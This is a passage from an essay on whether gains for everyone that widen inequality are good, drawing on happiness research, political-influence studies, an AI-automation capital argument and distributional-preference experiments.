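A later and much larger experiment fits the example better. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Dennis Egger and colleagues studied transfers of about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 households across 653 villages. Recipients spent much of the money locally, so non-recipients' consumption also rose, by about 13 per cent, while prices hardly changed. The researchers found no clear fall in non-recipients' psychological well-being. This suggests that a neighbour's windfall does less harm when some of it reaches everyone else. However, the non-recipients' gains were similar in proportion to the recipients', whereas in our example the poorest of the four people gains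 10 per cent and the richest gains 200 per cent.

### China's long boom

The economist Richard Easterlin argued from the 1970s onwards that a country's average happiness does not rise with its income over the long run, even though richer people within a country are happier than poorer ones. If that is right, it suggests that g is close to 1. Milanovic treated Easterlin's claim as a uniform finding in 2007, but Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed it the following year. They found that people in richer countries report more satisfaction with their lives and that economic growth tends to raise it.

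China is one of the hardest cases for the view that higher income means higher well-being. Easterlin, Wang and Wang report in *Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015* that real output per person rose more than fivefold in those years. By 2012 the average urban household had about one colour television, one washing machine and one refrigerator, and one in five had a car. All of these had been very rare in the countryside in 1990.

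Life satisfaction in China, however, fell sharply in the early 1990s and reached its lowest point in the 2000s, according to an account of Easterlin's earlier work published by the University of Southern California. By 2010 it had recovered to about its original level or slightly below. China also went from one of the world's most equal countries in life satisfaction to one of the least equal. Among the poorest third, the share of people who were highly satisfied fell from about two thirds in 1990 to about two fifths in 2010, while among the richest third it rose slightly.

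The formula predicts this pattern if g is large enough to outweigh the gains of the poor but not those of the rich. But we can't attribute all of it to comparison. In the 1990s China's state enterprises laid off tens of millions of workers who had expected jobs for life, along with housing, health care and pensions from their employers. Losing that security gave them a reason to be dissatisfied even if nobody else had become rich. Easterlin and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to unemployment and the loss of this safety net. They point out that life satisfaction began to recover once unemployment eased and the government rebuilt some of the protection.

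So the Chinese figures are better evidence that income is an incomplete measure of well-being than that inequality cancelled out the gains from growth.

### Inequality as an externality

Morten Nyborg Støstad and Frank Cowell take a different approach in *Inequality as an Externality* (2024). An externality is an effect of someone's activity on other people that the person has no financial reason to consider, such as smoke from a factory. Støstad and Cowell model inequality this way, so each person's well-being depends on how unequal society is as well as on their own consumption and work. The harm might come from crime, distrust, politics or envy, and they don't have to specify which in the model.

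This gives a government a reason to tax high incomes even if it cares only about total well-being. Someone whose income rises from 40 to 120 makes society more unequal for everyone, but considers only their own gain when deciding how much to earn. A tax can make them take the harm to others into account, as a pollution tax does. Støstad and Cowell find that the best tax rate on top incomes is very sensitive to the size of the externality.

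A simple version shows how this differs from comparison with the mean:

well-being = ln(own consumption) − h × Gini

The number h is the harm that inequality does to each person. In the four-person example, the Gini coefficient rises by 0.185. The poorest person loses if h is more than about 0.52, the second-poorest if it is more than 0.99, and the third if it is more than 2.19.

Suppose instead that everyone's consumption doubles. The Gini stays the same, so everyone keeps the full benefit, however large h is. In the comparison model, a g of 0.5 would cancel half of the benefit. So a study can find that inequality has no effect on well-being even when other people's incomes have a large effect.

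### Are people less happy in unequal places?

For many years the common view was that inequality harms mental health. The review *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* describes an earlier meta-analysis that pooled the results of 12 studies and found a 19 per cent higher risk of depression in more unequal populations. Another meta-analysis, which pooled nine studies and covered any mental health difficulty, found a very small average effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

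The psychologist Nicolas Sommet led a far larger meta-analysis, published in *Nature* in November 2025. The LIVES Centre, Sommet's institute in Lausanne, describes it in *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026). The study pooled 168 studies with more than 11 million participants in over 38,000 geographical units. The average effect of inequality on well-being and mental health was equivalent to zero. This is a stronger result than failing to find an effect, because it means any average effect is probably too small to matter.

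Sommet was at first convinced by *The Spirit Level*, Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett's book arguing that inequality makes societies sick and unhappy. Journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, which would make inequality look more harmful than it is, so the team asked other researchers for unpublished results. The team also tried 1,536 alternative statistical models and repeated the analysis with Gallup data on up to two million people in more than 150 countries.

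The weakness is that about 80 per cent of the studies had a high risk of bias. Some had samples that were too small, and some did not control for important differences between places. Pooling studies doesn't remove a bias they share, and poor measurement can make a real effect look smaller than it is. But better studies have reached similar results. *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness* (Sommet and Elliot, 2022) combined county Gini coefficients with survey answers from more than 13,000 Americans, and also used panels that followed the same people over time. It too found effects equivalent to zero.

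An average effect of zero can also hide harm to some people. The LIVES Centre reports that greater inequality was associated with worse mental health in lower-income samples. It was also associated with lower well-being when inflation was high, and with slightly higher well-being when prices were stable. These results are less certain than the main result because they come from a secondary analysis that searched more than 500 World Bank indicators. But the poorest person gains least in the four-person example, and evidence about people on low incomes is more relevant to that person than the overall average.

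In terms of the two formulas, the meta-analysis is mainly evidence about h. Two towns can have the same mean income but different Gini coefficients. If people compare themselves only with the mean, residents with equal incomes will be equally happy in both towns, even if g is 1. A study that controls for people's own incomes would then find no effect of the Gini, although a rise in the mean would hurt everyone whose income stayed the same. In the first Kenyan experiment, life satisfaction likewise fell when a village's average wealth rose but did not respond to changes in its inequality.

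Sommet's results are therefore a serious problem for the claim, made by Glick, Lozada and Bush among others, that living in an unequal society causes stress that lowers well-being. The results don't refute Luttmer or show that the poorest person in the example gains. Comparisons between places also can't detect harm that inequality does to a whole country, for instance through national politics, because that harm affects equal and unequal counties alike.

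### Whom do people compare themselves with?

The basic formula assumes that everyone compares themselves with the mean of the whole society, but people more often compare themselves with particular groups. Milanovic describes economists recruited to the World Bank's local offices, who are very happy at first because they earn much more than other people in their country. After a few years they learn that economists just like them at headquarters earn several times as much, and they become demoralised. Their incomes haven't changed, but they have a new peer group. For the same reason, Milanovic sees no point in measuring inequality between the fifteenth-century Japanese and Maya, who knew nothing of each other.

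Suppose each of the four people compares themselves only with the next person up, so that person's consumption replaces the mean in the formula. For the poorest person, the comparison figure then rises from 20 to 24 instead of doubling as the mean did, and they lose only if g is more than 0.52. The second-poorest loses if g is more than 0.45. The third, whose comparison figure rises from 40 to 120, loses if g is more than 0.37. This reverses the earlier order, so the person just below the top now has the strongest reason to feel left behind.

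In *Mobile but Miserable*, Allmis, Elliott and colleagues (2026) build a fuller model of such comparisons and use it to study social mobility. People in the model have high or low ability and rich or poor parents, which gives four classes of equal size. Earning potential depends mainly on parents when mobility is low and mainly on ability when it is high. People suffer when they consume less than a friend, and doubling the gap more than doubles the harm.

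An increase in mobility raises the earning potential of able people from poor families and lowers that of less able people from rich ones. This narrows the gaps between people of the same ability and widens those between people from the same background. If the harm from a gap is the square of its size, narrowing a gap from 30 to 29 reduces harm by 59, while widening one from 10 to 11 adds 21. More mobility therefore helps when mobility is low, because the gaps between people of the same ability are then the larger ones. Once mobility is high, the gaps between people from the same background are larger, and a further increase does more harm than good. Allmis and colleagues prove this for any welfare function that rises with each person's well-being and doesn't favour inequality.

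American data fit the prediction, though not closely. The correlation between mobility and well-being is 0.27 across the least mobile third of counties and −0.08 across the most mobile third. The second figure is very small, and counties differ in many other ways.

In the model, people with low ability and poor parents gain no earning power when mobility rises, but they may still consume more because they feel pressure to keep up with friends who have become richer. They fund this by working more or by spending less on things their friends don't notice. Their higher consumption is then a sign that they are worse off, but a statistician who looked only at spending would record it as an improvement.

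When mobility is low, more friendships between people of different backgrounds reduce welfare in the model, because poorer people see more of what they lack. Allmis and colleagues argue that policies to mix social circles should accompany policies to widen opportunity, not that governments should keep rich and poor apart. Still, treating painful comparisons as a social harm like any other can lead to strange recommendations. For example, if all the harm came from seeing what others have, keeping the rich out of sight would do as much good as taxing them.

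### Should envy count?

Feldstein, who counts only material well-being, refuses to weigh what his "spiteful egalitarian" calls "the extra pain of living in a more unequal world".

Milanovic gives two replies. One is that ethics is not economists' job. If many people feel envy, other people's incomes already affect their welfare, and economists have to include that effect whether or not they approve of it. He leaves improving human nature to ministers of religion, and says economists can revise their assumptions once the ministers have succeeded.

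This is convincing as advice about predicting behaviour, because an economist who ignored envy would be wrong about wages, spending and votes. But Feldstein is asking whether a change is good, and an economist can't answer that without some view about ethics. The claim that every feeling should count is itself an ethical view, so an economist who sets ethics aside can't rely on it.

Milanovic also argues that it is inconsistent to care about poverty but not inequality, since caring about the poor means that other people's incomes affect one's own welfare too. But Feldstein can think that poverty is bad for the poor and that governments should reduce it without claiming that it lowers his own well-being.

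Milanovic also replies that what looks like envy is often a sense of justice. He gives the example of an economist who accepts a conference fee and then finds that everyone else received far more. The fee still leaves the economist better off, but by less than if everyone had received the same modest amount, because the economist suspects unfair treatment. He writes that "one person's envy is another person's justice" in a dispute such as the one over land reform in Zimbabwe.

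In many real cases, people resent the rich because they believe the rich gained unfairly, but this changes the argument. If the gains were unfair, that is an objection by itself, even if the victims never found out. If the gains were fair, the resentment rests on a mistake, and it's less clear why it should count against the change.

One can leave ill will out of the calculation without sharing Feldstein's narrow focus on material goods. Harsanyi, whose theorem favours adding up individual utilities, argued in 1977 that the sum should exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought concern for other people gives us a reason to help them get what they want, but not to help them hurt someone else. In a related argument, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin said that a government fails to treat people as equals if it counts their preferences about what others should have.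 If it counts my wish that you have less, your share depends partly on how much I dislike you.

One could object that envy is painful, and that we should count this pain even if we ignore the envious person's wish that a neighbour had less. But suppose a bigot is miserable because an interracial couple has moved in next door. Few people would think his distress makes the couple's happiness any less of an improvement. If distress caused by ill will should count for nothing in that case, it is hard to see why it should count when the ill will is towards a rich person.

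However, much of the harm from falling behind involves no ill will. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that in most of Europe a day labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. As others grow richer, it costs more to dress acceptably for a job interview or to send a child to a friend's birthday party with a present. Someone who can't afford these things is excluded from ordinary life, even if they don't wish anyone else had less. Rawls also thought that some envy is excusable, when inequality is so great that it damages people's self-respect and we can't reasonably expect them not to feel it.

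Losses from positional goods have even less to do with spite. The parent who pays for a tutor to keep a child's place in the queue may wish the other parents well, but now has 9 units left instead of 10. That should count as a loss under Feldstein's own standard of material well-being.

Someone can leave out spite and still conclude that the poorest person loses. Suppose g is 0.5, and half of the effect is spite while the rest is shame, exclusion and competition for scarce places. Without the spite, g is 0.25. The poorest person is still worse off, since the threshold is 0.14, but the second-poorest is now slightly better off. We can't use happiness surveys to make this division, because people who report being "not too happy" don't have to give the reason.

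## Does a wider gap give the rich power over everyone else?

Even without envy, the poorest person in the four-person example might have a reason to object to the change. Suppose the richest person uses the new fortune to buy the local newspaper, the firm where the poorest person works and the house the poorest person rents. The poorest person now consumes 11 instead of 10, but depends on the richest person for work, housing and local news.

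O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, thinks inequality is bad because of how it affects relations between people. Large gaps can mark some people as inferior, let some dominate others, weaken self-respect, encourage servility and undermine fellow feeling. He calls this view non-intrinsic egalitarianism. Telic egalitarians object to the gap in Parfit's Divided World, where two populations have never heard of each other. O'Neill sees no egalitarian objection there, because neither population can dominate or look down on the other. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when someone has done wrong, but O'Neill's objection can also apply to a gap created by luck, such as when an oil strike lets one neighbour dominate another.

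The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had defended a similar ideal, now known as relational equality, in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999). She argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and let people live together as equals, rather than compensate people for bad luck. Once everyone has enough to take part in society as an equal, further differences in income trouble her much less, as long as people can't easily turn income into status or political influence.

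O'Neill is more pessimistic about that proviso. He thinks it is a "deep social fact" that people can relate as equals only where there are no substantial inequalities of condition. He presents this empirical claim as plausible but cites no data. Unequal incomes and unequal relationships don't always occur together. A footballer can earn a fortune without gaining authority over anyone, and a caste system can survive between families with equal incomes.

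### Scanlon's list

Scanlon sets out several objections to inequality in *When Does Equality Matter?*, which apply to different kinds of gap. One objection, about status, is that poverty can force people to live in a way their society regards as shameful. This harm depends on social norms as well as incomes.

Another objection is that people want good options but also have reason not to be under someone else's power. A landlord who could evict a tenant at will has power over that tenant even if the eviction never happens. Extra consumption may improve the tenant's options, but it does not reduce the landlord's power.

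Scanlon also objects that economic inequality can make institutions unfair. Children of rich families start with large advantages in competing for jobs, and rich adults find it easier to win office, influence officials and steer public debate. He thinks poor people have reason to want fair treatment even if it doesn't make them better off.

He describes the levelling-down objection as "largely the older envy objection with a doctorate". He replies that ending stigma or domination is a good reason to narrow a gap even if the poor become no richer. This reply works against critics who count only money, but against those who count well-being it works only if freedom from domination is good for people, in which case someone does benefit, or if it matters apart from anyone's well-being.

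O'Neill accepts both possibilities. He compares an affluent, class-ridden society, where half the people have a well-being of 100 and half 150, with a classless one where everyone has 99. He thinks the classless society could be better overall even if these figures already include the benefits of self-respect and independence, so that everyone in it is worse off. That means giving up the Pareto principle, and it is hard to see why better relations between people should outweigh a loss to everyone who has them.

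But O'Neill doesn't value equal numbers for their own sake. In another of his cases, two groups take turns oppressing each other and everyone ends at 75. He sees nothing good about that equality, whereas a telic egalitarian has to call it an improvement in one respect.

Most people who worry about power can make their case without going as far as O'Neill. They can say that the poorest person in the example has gained a unit of consumption but lost something worth more, so the change isn't a Pareto improvement in well-being.

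### Spending more and counting for less

Political influence depends partly on how much a person spends compared with everyone else. A candidate can answer only so many calls, and an advertisement has less effect if an opponent runs ten. Suppose each of the four people spends an amount equal to a tenth of their consumption on politics, and their influence is proportional to that amount.

| | Spending before | Share of influence before | Spending after | Share of influence after |
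|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| Second | 2 | 20% | 2.4 | 12% |
| Third | 3 | 30% | 4.5 | 22.5% |
| Richest | 4 | 40% | 12 | 60% |

The three poorer people spend more than before but have less influence. At the start they could together outspend the richest person by 6 to 4, but afterwards the richest person outspends them by 12 to 8. Shares of influence always add up to 100 per cent, so no change can increase everyone's share. If everyone's consumption doubled, the absolute gaps would widen but the shares would stay the same, so this objection applies only to wider ratios.

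The rich probably gain less power than the model implies, because everyone still has one vote and spending has diminishing returns. If influence is proportional to the square root of spending, the poorest person's share of influence falls from 16 to 13 per cent and the richest person's rises from 33 to 42 per cent.

People who lose influence can then lose consumption too. Suppose the richest person persuades the government to abolish a wage subsidy worth 2 units to the poorest. The poorest person's consumption falls from 11 to 9, below where it started. But this happens only if the two disagree about policy and the government sides with the richer one.

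### Whose opinions predict policy?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and recorded whether the change happened within four years.

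Gilens and Page find that the opinions of people with median incomes and of the affluent both predict policy when each group is examined separately, with coefficients of 0.64 and 0.81. When they put both groups and the interest groups into one model, the median coefficient falls to 0.03 and the affluent one is 0.76. If everyone else is neutral, a policy's chance of adoption rises from 18 to 45 per cent as support among the affluent rises from 20 to 80 per cent. When only support among people with median incomes varies, the chance stays at about 30 per cent.

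The median-income and affluent groups usually agree, so it is hard to tell which of them policy follows. Their opinions have a correlation of 0.78, even after a correction for survey error. Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data. When he set the true coefficient for the median group at about 0.4, more than half that for the affluent group, the method still gave an estimate of practically zero in over 20 per cent of trials.

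Bashir also looked at the 185 proposals on which the two groups took opposite sides, and found that the median group got its way on 47 per cent of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), also looked only at such disagreements, and found that the affluent won 53 per cent of them.

These figures show that the rich don't always win, but not that the groups have equal influence. About two thirds of the proposals in the data failed, so a group that opposed every proposal would have got its way about two thirds of the time without influencing anyone. Bashir notes that when the median group and the rich disagreed, the median group favoured the status quo more often. Gilens also replies that getting what you want because richer people happen to want it is not real democratic influence. This resembles Scanlon's point about control, since people in that position depend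 on the rich continuing to agree with them.

A newer criticism concerns studies, including Gilens's earlier work, that covered only proposals on which the groups' levels of support differed. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this restriction produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when we combine the parts.

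| Who likes the proposal more | Support among poorer group | Support among richer group | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer group | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Richer group | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Poorer group | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| Poorer group | 70% | 50% | 45% |

Within each pair of rows, a proposal with ten points more support from both groups has a ten-point higher chance of adoption. But if we fit one line through all four rows, the chance of adoption rises with the richer group's support and not with the poorer group's, so we would wrongly conclude that the poor have no influence on policy.

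The richer group still has an advantage in these figures. The proposals it likes more pass 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 40 per cent for the others. Enns calls this sort of difference "a different type of policy advantage" in a blog exchange, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?* (2026). His criticism doesn't apply directly to Gilens and Page's 2014 model, which used all the proposals.

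### Does the advantage grow with the gap?

If the rich have more influence because they have more money, their advantage should be largest where inequality is greatest. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, tested this with about 3,000 policy proposals from 30 European countries. They measured the share of each income group that wanted what the government ended up doing. It was 53.7 per cent for the poorest fifth, 55.1 for the middle three fifths and 57.1 for the richest fifth.

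This advantage is small but persistent, appearing in 92 per cent of the years they studied. However, they found no significant link between its size and a country's Gini coefficient, voter turnout, union membership or rules on disclosing campaign donations. The Gini estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error more than twice its size. The data are consistent with a 0.1 rise in the Gini adding two percentage points to the richest fifth's lead, which now averages 3.4.

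Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. Together, these suggest that policy follows the preferences of the rich more closely than those of other people, but the results depend heavily on the statistical model. The difference was also smaller in the United States than in other rich democracies, although the United States is more unequal and relies on private money for campaigns. We would expect the opposite if money were the main cause. Other explanations include poorer people voting less often and politicians coming mostly from well-off families.

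There is reasonable evidence that governments respond more to the rich, but little evidence that a wider gap makes them do so. These studies also provide little evidence about the very rich. The affluent Americans in Gilens and Page's study had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page found that the top 2 per cent hold views similar to those of the top 10 per cent, and argue that the truly rich probably have even more influence. But opinion surveys don't measure what an individual billionaire gets by owning a television station or threatening to close a factory.

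### If a few people owned all the robots

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation by artificial intelligence would create a much wider gap, because capital would become concentrated without limit unless governments taxed it.

Until now, they think, accumulating capital has limited its own effect on inequality. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. As owners accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and wages rise. But if robots can do all the work, extra capital stays useful without workers, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Since rich people also tend to save more and earn higher returns,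 their share would keep growing.

Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital. A flat consumption tax, paid back to everyone equally, could support the poor without discouraging saving, but ownership would still end up entirely concentrated. They want to redistribute capital itself so that "real power" stays widely distributed. They add that spreading power is presumably the main reason to keep private property at all in such a world, since the state could otherwise own everything and share out the income.

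The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026). He reasons that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything, and he asks whether it would then matter who owns the robots. He also expects people to keep paying for human art, company and performance, which would give people work. He thinks Trammell and Patel are worried that people who have all they need will be unhappy because somebody else has more.

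Thompson answers the fear that people without capital would go hungry, and partly answers the claim that their labour would earn nothing, but he doesn't answer the argument about power. Someone whose food, medicine and news all come from another person's machines depends on the owner's goodwill, even if the owner is generous. Thompson expects ideas about property to change in a world of abundance, but changing the law of property takes political power, and people without capital might no longer have enough of it.

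Trammell and Patel explain why a guaranteed income wouldn't be enough to keep power widely held. They say much less about how much growth is worth giving up to keep it that way, although they accept that taxing capital would slow growth more after full automation than it does today. Their proposal also requires the public to be powerful enough to impose the tax. They suggest that people the economy no longer needs could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction. A reader commented on the essay that this would give a self-interested state a reason to want fewer people, which makes it a poor foundation for democracy.

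### Could rules do the job instead?

Someone who welcomes gains for everyone can accept that wealth brings power and still welcome the four-person change. The harm comes from what the richest person can buy, so the government could stop the sale of influence without taking away the 80 extra units. This fits Anderson's view that differences in income matter less when people can't convert them into standing or influence. Rawls, whom O'Neill quotes, likewise objected to monopolies and to elections dominated by a wealthy few as unfair.

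Suppose the law caps each person's political spending at 2 units. Before the change, the four people spend 1, 2, 2 and 2, and afterwards they spend 1.1, 2, 2 and 2. The poorest person's share of influence rises from 14.3 to 15.5 per cent, and everyone keeps their extra consumption. If such a cap works, the argument about political spending supports adopting it rather than rejecting the growth.

A cap on campaign spending would still leave the rich with other kinds of power. The richest person could buy the newspaper. A town's main employer could influence officials without donating, because they already know how much a closure would hurt the town. The poorest person would still need protection from their landlord. Limiting these kinds of power would take laws on tenancy, employment, monopoly and media ownership, and the richest person has a reason to oppose each of them.

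Wider gaps make those laws harder to defend. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out that large groups organise poorly when each member has little at stake. Suppose a tax takes a billion dollars from one owner and shares it among 330 million people. The owner could spend hundreds of millions of dollars to get the tax repealed and still gain. Each of the others would lose about $3, so they have little reason to give up an afternoon to fight the repeal.

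Owners can also move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital. If returns are 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all new investment in the other country, it takes around a decade for the investor to have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax. If full automation raised returns to 100 per cent, it would take less than a year, so a government acting alone could lose much of its tax base before the next election.

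Persson and Sundell find that disclosure requirements make no clear difference, but disclosure is a much weaker rule than a limit on donations, so their results don't settle whether rules work. The modest advantage of the richest fifth in Europe suggests that democracies can cope with the gaps they have now. We can't infer from this whether they could cope if a few people owned nearly everything. Those people would also have a large say over any new rules, so anyone who relies on rules to make such a gap safe has reason to put them in place before it opens.

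## Do people turn down gains for all, and what explains it?

Milanovic guessed that people at a conference would throw away 25 cents after watching someone else receive $20,000. Experimenters have tested similar guesses with smaller sums of real money and with questionnaires about imaginary societies. People do turn down gains for all, but how often they do so varies a great deal depending on whether they are comparing distributions on paper, voting on their own incomes or responding to someone who has just made them a stingy offer.

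### Ranking imaginary societies

The economists Amiel and Cowell (1999) spent years asking students in several countries whether they accepted the assumptions behind measures of inequality and welfare. According to Jancewicz, their first large questionnaire was about inequality and went to 1,108 students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Germany. In later questionnaires about social welfare, many students denied that raising one person's income, with everyone else's unchanged, always makes society better off.

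That isn't necessarily a rejection of the Pareto principle. *Monotonicity and the Pareto Principle* (Amiel and Cowell, 1993) shows that the two principles are not equivalent if people care how income is distributed. The students may have thought that people suffer when a neighbour gets rich.

Traub, Seidl and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, had 252 students in Hannover rank 12 income distributions from best to worst. Each distribution had five incomes, one for each fifth of an imaginary country's population. One pair closely resembles the four-person example. The incomes are €20,000, €25,000, €30,000, €35,000 and €40,000 in the first society, and €35,000, €35,000, €35,000, €45,000 and €90,000 in the second. Every fifth has more in the second society, but inequality is also higher, with a Gini coefficient of 0.20 instead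 of 0.13.

The students worked in four groups. One group saw the figures as lottery prizes. A second saw them as incomes, but each student's ranking still affected only that student's payment. In the third group, one student's ranking set the payments for five people, including that student, and in the fourth it set them for five others. The payments were a thousandth of the incomes, so a student could earn up to €125. The table shows how often students ranked a distribution above one that was at least as high for each fifth and higher for some. It leaves out the most obvious cases, in which the lowest income in one distribution was at least as high as the highest in the other.

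| | Lottery | Own payment only | Self and others | Others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better distribution was less spread out | 7% | 7% | 16% | 17% |
| Better distribution was more spread out | 7% | 8% | 20% | 19% |

If concern for equality had caused most of these reversals, they would be much more common in the second row. The difference is at most about four percentage points and is not statistically significant in any group, so Traub and colleagues attribute the reversals mainly to error. The rankings of perfect equality support this explanation. The students who decided for themselves and others made the most reversals, yet they ranked the society where everyone gets €30,000 lower than any other group did. Concern for equality could still have had an effect too small to detect in a sample of this size. It is unclear why students made more than twice as many reversals when other people's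 money was at stake, though they may have checked their answers less carefully.

Surveys give egalitarians little support in any case, because respondents accept egalitarian principles less often. In the same experiment, students accepted the transfer principle, which favours moving money from a richer person to a poorer one, in only 46 to 65 per cent of comparisons. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) asked 1,028 French adults which of two distributions was more unequal. The answers agreed with the transfer principle 38 per cent of the time, or 52 per cent among people who passed four comprehension questions. Some of the remaining disagreement seems reasonable. If a transfer changes incomes from (1, 2, 5, 6) to (1, 3, 4, 6), the poorest person gets nothing and falls further behind the second poorest.

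### Voting on gains

People voting on a change to their own income have more reason to be careful, but also to be envious. Beckman, Zheng and colleagues ran experiments in several countries in which people could support or oppose Pareto gains in money (*Envy, malice and Pareto efficiency*, 2002). Opposition reached 60 per cent in some cases, but fell to 10 per cent overall when people decided before learning which position they would occupy.

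Beckman and colleagues think the second figure carries more moral weight, because people who don't know their own position can't favour it. But people in that situation still have a selfish reason to accept the gain. If every position pays more than before, someone who might end up in any of them has better prospects, however much they dislike risk. The 90 per cent may have chosen out of self-interest. In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey of such studies, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) report that people choose differently behind a veil of ignorance than they do in other roles.

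In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (2005), the economists Fredrik Carlsson, Dinky Daruvala and Olof Johansson-Stenman tried to separate dislike of inequality from dislike of risk. They asked students in Sweden to choose on behalf of an imaginary grandchild. Some choices were between lotteries over the grandchild's income, to measure attitudes to risk. In others, the students knew the grandchild would earn the average income and chose between more and less equal societies. Many would accept a lower income for the grandchild in exchange for more equality, even though that income was certain. However, they may have expected a more equal society to benefit the grandchild in other ways, such as through less crime or friendlier neighbours. The economists also derived welfare functions that fall when very high incomes rise.

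*The Behavioral Tradeoff between Efficiency and Equity when a Majority Rules* reports voting games in which nearly half of those who would neither gain nor lose voted against a Pareto improvement. The same option won wide support when a fair random draw was involved, even though the final payments were just as unequal, so these voters can't have been objecting only to the inequality.

Children behave in a similar way. Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson (2012) told six- to eight-year-olds about two boys who had both cleaned their room, and gave them five erasers to share between the boys as a reward. Most children gave each boy two and threw the fifth away. When they learned that one boy had done more work, they gave him the extra eraser. Shaw and Olson later found that children were more willing to hand out the spare item if the recipient was chosen with a fair spinner. The children seem to have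 wasted the eraser to avoid favouritism.

### Destroying other people's money

In *Pareto Damaging Behaviors*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) had 58 people at Berkeley divide tokens between themselves and a stranger 50 times. The computer set the options so that subjects had to give up many tokens to be generous but could easily waste them. For example, a subject might be able to keep up to 60 tokens while the stranger got up to 20, or keep up to 30 while the stranger got up to 70. A subject who kept 60 and gave the stranger 5 would destroy 15 of the stranger's possible tokens and help nobody. One who kept 45 and gave the stranger 20 would destroy 15 of their own, which would narrow the gap.

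Fisman and colleagues excluded five subjects who often threw away money for both people, along with a few stray choices of the same kind. Of the remaining 2,636 choices, 29 per cent destroyed money that one person could have had at no cost to the other. In 513 choices only the stranger lost money. Of these, 424 widened the gap between the two people and 89, about 3 per cent of all choices, narrowed it. In another 213 choices only the subject lost money, and all of these made the result more equal.

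Subjects who wanted equality mostly gave up their own money to get it. Subjects mostly destroyed a stranger's money when they already had more than the stranger, and not all who did this were malicious. Seven kept as much as they could and then seemed to pick the stranger's amount at random, while only three consistently gave the stranger as little as possible.

A later experiment comes closer to testing whether people count the richest person's gain against a change. Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020), in *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, had online workers choose between two imaginary societies of seven people. Each worker was one of the seven and had the same income in both. Workers were 30 percentage points more likely to choose a society if its poorest member had more, but 11 points less likely if its richest member had more. They were also 9 points less likely to choose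 it if the person ranked just above them had more. The income of the person two places above them made no difference.

The dislike of the next person up was equally strong among Democrats and Republicans, but Fisman and colleagues could no longer detect it when choices could lead to real payments. The dislike of the top income survived. (The real payments were a ten-thousandth of the listed incomes, so $140,000 became $14, and no one is likely to resent a neighbour for that.)

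Strong egalitarians need a negative weight on the top income to justify rejecting the last step of the four-person change, in which only the richest person gains. But this weight was estimated mostly from choices that raised some people's incomes and lowered others', and few subjects faced a pure gain. The weight also depends on subjects' politics. The top income had no clear effect among people who thought incomes in the United States were already fair. That suggests the others were expressing a view about how rich Americans get or use their money, which the bars on the screen didn't show.

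### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to divide a sum such as $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. An offer of $2 is a Pareto improvement in money over nothing, so a responder who rejects it turns down a gain for both.

Many people turn down gains for all in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues (2004) found that proposers offered 40 per cent of the sum on average and that responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Responders reject offers of less than a fifth about half the time. But when Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the game in Indian villages for sums worth months of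 wages, hardly anyone turned down even a low offer.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed the best-known explanation. In their model, a person's utility is

own income − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

The average shortfall is the sum of the gaps between this person and everyone richer, divided by the number of other people. The average lead is calculated the same way, using the gaps between this person and everyone poorer. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is less than 1 and that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. A responder who accepts $2 out of $10 is $6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α. Rejecting is worth 0, so they reject if α is more than a third.

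In the four-person example, the poorest person's consumption rises by 1 but their average shortfall rises from 20 to 52, so they would oppose the change if α were more than 1/32. To fit the results of ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt supposed that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. If so, 70 per cent of people would oppose the change if they were in either of the two poorest positions. With Fehr and Schmidt's suggested values of β, 40 per cent would oppose it in the third-poorest position and nobody would in the richest.

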